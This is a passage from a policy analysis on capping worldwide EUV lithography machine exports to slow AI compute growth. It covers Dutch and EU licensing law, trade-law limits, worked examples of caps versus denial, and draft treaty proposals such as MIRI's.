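| Number | Zero, never published | A published total, with a share for each state |
| Consent | The Netherlands, under American pressure | Supplier and buyer states, including China |
| In return | Nothing for China | Something for each party, such as machines for China and restraint by its rivals |
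| Who checks | ASML and Dutch officials | Inspectors whom all parties accept |
| How long | Until a Dutch minister signs a licence | A fixed term, or until agreed conditions hold |
| Breach | Dutch authorities can act against an unlicensed exporter | Penalties that the parties have agreed in advance |
| Withdrawal | The Netherlands can change its mind at any time | A notice period, and a rule for machines already installed |

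A limit of zero is much easier to police than a limit of 30. With a limit of zero, finding one complete ASML EUV machine in China would prove a violation. If China were allowed five machines a year, inspectors would have to identify those five and show that there was no sixth. Even with a limit of zero, nobody could settle the American allegation of June 2026, because the governments had not agreed on a procedure for doing so.

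A cap would also have to cover EUV machines that ASML does not build. China is developing its own, though the AI Futures Project does not expect large-scale commercial use before the late 2030s. A treaty that counted only Dutch deliveries would leave these machines out. To count them, inspectors would need access to Chinese toolmakers, which the denial never required.

A state that left the agreement would keep the machines on its territory. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that departing states might seize whatever AI resources they host, so the choice of location affects enforcement. EUV machines are less useful to seize than most equipment because they need constant servicing and parts from ASML. The EU's control list also covers EUV masks and pellicles, the thin membranes that protect masks from dust,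 according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025), and governments could withhold these supplies too.

Punishing the supplier would be harder. If the Netherlands licensed more machines than the cap allowed, the buyers of the extra machines would have little reason to complain.

### Refusing one buyer does not lower the total

Suppose a manufacturer builds 50 EUV machines a year and has more orders than it can fill. Chipmakers in one country want 10. If the manufacturer's government blocks those sales, the 10 machines go to the next customers on the waiting list, and 50 still ship. If governments agree on a cap of 30 a year, the world gets 20 fewer machines every year.

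| New machines installed by the end of | No limit | One country refused | Cap of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Year 2 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Year 3 | 150 | 150 | 90 |
| Year 4 | 200 | 200 | 120 |
| Year 5 | 250 | 250 | 150 |

Refusing to sell to one country changes only who owns the machines. After five years, that country has none instead of 50, and everyone else has 250 instead of 200.

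The example depends on the waiting list. If the other customers wanted only 40 machines a year, the refusal would lower the total to 40 a year, or 200 after five years. ASML has probably been in both situations. It seems to have had spare capacity in 2024, but Reuters' *ASML CEO sees tight supply in booming chip market* reports that by May 2026 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected chip supply to stay tight for the foreseeable future. In such a market, a machine refused to China very likely goes to someone else. Over time, ASML might have built bigger factories if it had expected Chinese orders. The denial may therefore have held down the world total somewhat, but nobody designed it to do so.

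A cap works slowly when chipmakers already own many machines. If they had 200 at the start of the example, they would have 450 after five years without a cap and 350 with it, or 22% fewer. New machines also get faster. If each year's models processed 10% more wafers than the previous year's, the 30 machines added in year five would process as many wafers as 44 from year one. Negotiators would have to decide whether to cap the number of machines or the number of wafers they can process, and whether upgrades to older machines count. The Dutch controls on upgrades to immersion DUV machines offer a model for covering upgrades.

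China would presumably want some of the machines in return for accepting a cap. If the refused country in the example got 5 of the 30 each year, the new machines would be divided like this:

| After five years | The refused country | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50 | 200 |
| Denial | 0 | 250 |
| Cap of 30, with 5 for the refused country | 25 | 125 |

Compared with denial, a negotiated cap would halve the number of new machines everyone else gets and give China 25 more. The United States and its allies would have to accept fewer machines to slow the growth of the world's chip supply, and also let China have some to win its consent.

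Somebody would also have to pay for the cap. If it cut sales from 50 machines a year to 30 and the price stayed at €200 million, the manufacturer would lose €4 billion a year in sales. But the manufacturer is a monopolist, and it could charge more if chipmakers were competing for fewer machines. At about €333 million each, 30 machines would bring in as much as 50 did before, and the chipmakers would bear the cost. Governments could also auction the rights to buy machines and collect some of the extra money.

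### Which EUV exports already need a licence

EU law lets companies export most dual-use goods to a few friendly countries under a general authorisation called EU001, without applying for their own licence. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) lists these countries as the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein, which leaves out Taiwan and South Korea.

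EU001 has exceptions. In the version set out by the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020), it covered every item on the EU control list except those on a separate list of exclusions. The present regulation also excludes certain items. If EUV machines are not among them, the position is as follows:

| Destination | What ASML needs from the Dutch government |
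|---|---|
| The Netherlands and other EU states | Normally nothing |
| The United States, Japan and the other EU001 countries | No separate licence |
| Taiwan, South Korea and China | An individual or global licence |

Dutch officials already issue licences for exports to Taiwan and South Korea, both large markets for ASML, so a quota could start with those licences. But the United States, which has pressed hardest for limits on China, can probably receive EUV machines without Dutch officials deciding on each order.

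Dutch export licences can limit the number of machines sold. An individual licence names one buyer but can cover several items, so the ministry could license 12 machines for TSMC and then stop. The European Union (2021) regulation mentions global licences with "quantitative limitations", which exporters may ask officials to split. The usual two-year limit on licences would suit a quota that the parties reviewed regularly. The Dutch order on DUV equipment, published in Staatscourant, also allows the minister to attach conditions and restrictions to licences.

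The ministry would have more trouble explaining why it had refused machine number 31. Under the EU regulation, officials must take into account all relevant considerations, including:

- international commitments, among them treaties that the state has ratified;
- sanctions and arms embargoes;
- national foreign and security policy;
- the intended use, and the risk that the goods will end up elsewhere.

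The Dutch government told parliament in 2023 that its practice concentrates on individual sales. Under its usual tests, the 31st machine for a Taiwanese factory is as acceptable as the 30th. A minister could argue that foreign policy requires a limit on the total, and the wording of the rules is broad enough to allow it. But ASML could lodge an objection and ask why the 31st machine is dangerous if the first 30 were not. The minister would have a much better answer if the Netherlands had ratified a treaty that set the limit at 30.

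Each refusal goes into the EU's shared database, and officials must review it within three years. Under a cap, a reputable chipmaker would be listed there only because the year's quota had run out. A waiting list would avoid this, and the Netherlands already has some experience of leaving an EUV application open.

### Would a quota on allies be legal?

The Netherlands could not easily start requiring licences for EUV exports to the United States. A national requirement like the one for DUV can cover only goods that are not on the common EU list, and *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*, an EU presentation, confirms that EUV machines are on it. The Dutch authorities could bar ASML from using EU001 only if they had reason to doubt that the company would follow the rules.

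The European Commission could remove EUV machines from EU001. American, Japanese and British orders would then need Dutch licences, as Taiwanese ones do now. The Commission would have to consult a group of national experts, and the European Parliament or the member states in the Council could object.

The quota would still not cover factories inside the EU. Only a short list of especially sensitive goods needs a licence to move between member states, and the Commission can change that list only to reflect commitments under export control regimes or ratified treaties. Without such a treaty, a chipmaker could avoid the quota by installing its machines in Ireland or Germany.

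Another route is a separate EU regulation on exports, which remains in force alongside the dual-use regulation and allows member states to restrict export quantities on grounds such as public security. The Dutch government could try to use it, but would have to explain how a machine in Arizona would threaten public security.

The EU has recently become more willing to control exports without worldwide agreement. Its 2025 control list included items that EU states supported but the international regimes could not agree on unanimously, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. Hogan Lovells describes this as a first. An update in November 2026 added more chipmaking equipment, according to AEB's *Check your material master*. But listing an item only means that exporting it requires a licence, so these updates are no precedent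 for a quota.

Quotas are harder to justify under world trade law. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods, generally forbids members to limit exports through quotas or licences. Article XXI makes an exception for certain measures that a state considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, including measures taken in an "emergency in international relations". The Netherlands could more easily use that exception to defend refusing a machine to a Chinese chipmaker with military ties than refusing one to Intel.

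In practice, consent would remove most of this problem. A trade dispute begins only when a member complains, and the states whose chipmakers buy EUV machines could agree in the treaty not to complain about the quota. A cap that the Netherlands imposed on its allies without their consent would be much more exposed to a complaint.

The Netherlands probably could not sign such a treaty alone, because trade policy is an exclusive power of the EU. Van der Lugt had already argued that American pressure on ASML was a European problem, not just a Dutch one. A treaty on quotas would be a European matter in law as well as in politics.

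### What existing proposals would do about the machines

Yglesias (2022), in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, suggested that ASML, an obscure Dutch manufacturer, could be the key to regulating AI. Later proposals have mostly put their numerical limits on chips or on training AI models, with chipmaking machines in a supporting role.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is an American non-profit that considers AI far more capable than humans a threat to humanity's survival. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and bring nearly all AI chips under inspection until such AI could be developed safely, which might take decades.

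The draft treats machines more strictly than chips. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, with each sale tracked. But any sale or transfer of equipment for making AI chips, including lithography machines, would need the consensus of an Executive Council, which would assess the risk of the recipient diverting the equipment or leaving the treaty. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor equipment.

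The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has notes on the draft treaty's chip production rules. They point out that AI chips are useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for much longer. A state could join the treaty, build up a chip industry with imported machines, and then withdraw. The notes list EUV machines among the inputs to monitor and present access to chips and equipment as a reason to join.

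The council would start with two members, the United States and China. The Netherlands would need approval from both for each EUV machine that ASML wanted to sell to TSMC. If they disagreed, ASML could not ship the machine, so the default for every buyer would be zero machines. The Netherlands would have no vote at first, but the council could later admit states with particular influence over AI development, and the Netherlands would have a strong claim to join because it is home to the only EUV maker.

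The draft also lets the council limit the number of AI chips the world produces each year to a level that allows for replacement and modest growth. This limit has nearly the same purpose as an EUV cap but applies at a later stage of production. It is more precise because it leaves phone chips alone, but a cap on machines is easier to check because chipmakers buy only dozens of machines a year, while AI chips number in the millions. The draft would also restrict research into better ways of making AI chips, which could stop chipmakers from making up for fewer machines with faster ones.

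EUV scanners are hard to classify under the draft. It lets members trade equipment for advanced chips that are not AI chips, but the same scanner can print both kinds. The draft leaves a fuller list of AI chipmaking equipment to an annex. If the annex classed EUV scanners as general equipment, the strict rule would not cover the most important machine in the factory.

Scher and colleagues cite arms control treaties as precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of fleets and made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The START treaty of 1991 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 deployed warheads each. The INF treaty of 1987 banned a class of nuclear missiles and allowed inspectors to weigh large vehicles leaving certain missile plants and x-ray some of them. Inspectors at ASML's factory would have to check only about one or two new EUV machines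 a week.

Rivals have accepted unequal limits before. In 1922 Japan agreed by treaty to a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, though in 1934 it announced it would leave the treaty. But these states were limiting weapons they already had or could build. China has no commercial EUV machines to give up, so it would have to offer something else, such as inspections or limits on its own EUV programme.

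Taiwan would need a special arrangement, since it could hardly sign a treaty as a state alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest modeling the arrangement on Taiwan's nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a condition on imports instead of a numerical limit. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, states could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of AI. The agreement would begin with a registry of chips, each with its own identity number, followed by random audits. The same condition could apply to EUV machines. The condition would not reduce the total, because every state that met it could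 buy as many as it liked.

Belfield also explains why suppliers of AI hardware have unusual power. The main group of nuclear exporters controls dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. EUV machines have only one, which makes them about as favourable a case for an export agreement as there could be.

Harack and colleagues study how states could verify compliance with an agreement but do not argue for a particular cap. They regard control of AI hardware and the technology for making it as one of the less speculative ways to influence who can reach a given level of capability. They also warn that such early controls are too blunt to solve every problem. A limit on EUV machines, for example, would restrict the supply of chips for hospitals' AI systems as well as weapons developers'.

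They note that no arms agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable, so the parties have to decide how much certainty they need. They give the example of a flawless verification system that covers 80% of a state's computing hardware, and leave open whether the other 20% matters. The answer is clearer for EUV, because 20% of the world's 250 machines would be 50, enough to supply a large chip industry in secret. A cap would have to account for nearly every machine, which ASML's records make possible.

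Counting machines also needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Some, such as built-in meters that record how much computing a chip has done, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Meanwhile, the dominance of a few companies in chip manufacturing may be ending. Ansari also notes that export controls alone do not show what a buyer does with the goods after the sale. A machine count has the same weakness, since it can show that a factory has 12 scanners but not whether they are printing AI chips.

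### Selling only to responsible buyers

In 2026 Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant that ASML's best machines should go only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely, peacefully, sustainably and under democratic control. Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. As van Gerven (2026) summarises it in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, their proposal would extend the restrictions beyond China to companies in allied countries.

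If the Netherlands can refuse a Chinese chipmaker because of what it might do with the machines, it can apply the same test to an American one. A test based on conduct would be easier to defend as a principle than one based on nationality, and buyers could meet it by changing their behaviour.

Van Gerven, an editor at the Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips, agrees that AI is advancing faster than governments can establish democratic oversight and that society is not preparing adequately for the risks. But he argues that only international agreements can put meaningful limits on AI.

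The worked example supports him on one point. Fouquet has been in contact with Musk about Terafab. If the Netherlands refused Terafab's order while supply was tight, other chipmakers would take the machines, so Terafab would have less capacity but the world total would stay the same. A refusal might therefore be enough to keep machines out of one person's hands, but it would do very little to slow the growth of computing power.

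If Musk builds Terafab in the United States, its order would probably fall under EU001, a general export authorisation, so the Dutch ministry would have no application to refuse. The Commission would have to change the authorisation before the ministry could test the buyer's conduct, and the US government would certainly notice the change.

Still, the two positions are closer than the headline of van Gerven's article suggests. An international agreement needs some means of enforcement, and export licences for the machines are among the few that already exist. A conduct test could become one of the agreement's terms, much as Belfield proposes for chips. Without an agreement, the Dutch government alone would have to judge which foreign companies were democratic and safe enough, and defend each judgement to those companies' governments.

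### How far the Chinese precedent reaches

The denial is strong evidence that a state whose supplier has no foreign competitors can enforce an export limit for years with only an ordinary licensing system. ASML's deliveries would therefore probably stay within a negotiated cap for as long as the Dutch government wanted them to.

Nobody asked for China's consent to the EUV denial, so the denial is not evidence that China would accept a limit. China's behaviour so far gives some reason for doubt. Its ambassador protested, and its secret EUV programme dates from the year the licence lapsed. A government spending heavily to become independent of a foreign supplier may not want to sign a treaty that gives foreigners a say over the same technology.

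No government has publicly offered China a cap above zero, so China has never turned one down. Even five EUV machines a year would help SMIC. They would be worth most to China in the next few years, before it has a commercial EUV machine of its own. China would therefore be more likely to accept an early offer than a late one.

It would be very hard to persuade Washington to support the same offer. American officials lobbied for months in 2018 and 2019 to stop a single machine from going to China, and the Senate's MATCH Act would make denial a legal requirement. Officials would worry that China might take the machines, learn from them and then leave the agreement. ASML could then stop servicing the machines, which would eventually halt production, but Chinese engineers would keep what they had learned.

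The denial offers the least evidence on whether the allies would limit themselves. It has never required a chipmaker outside China to give up an EUV machine, and some may have received theirs sooner because SMIC was not in the queue. A cap of 30 machines would cut ASML's planned 2026 deliveries of its standard model by more than half, and TSMC, Samsung and other established customers would bear most of the loss. The Dutch government is already resisting American limits on sales of older machines, even though those limits apply only to China.

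Supporters of a cap can reply that the allies have had no reason to limit themselves, because the denial was meant to hold back China, not the growth of AI. If their governments came to see that growth as a danger in itself, they might accept sacrifices they would reject today, as the naval powers did when they scrapped their own ships in 1922. This argument is reasonable, but the Chinese case provides no evidence that such a change would happen. A convincing early sign would be an American request that the Dutch also require licenses for American chipmakers' EUV orders.
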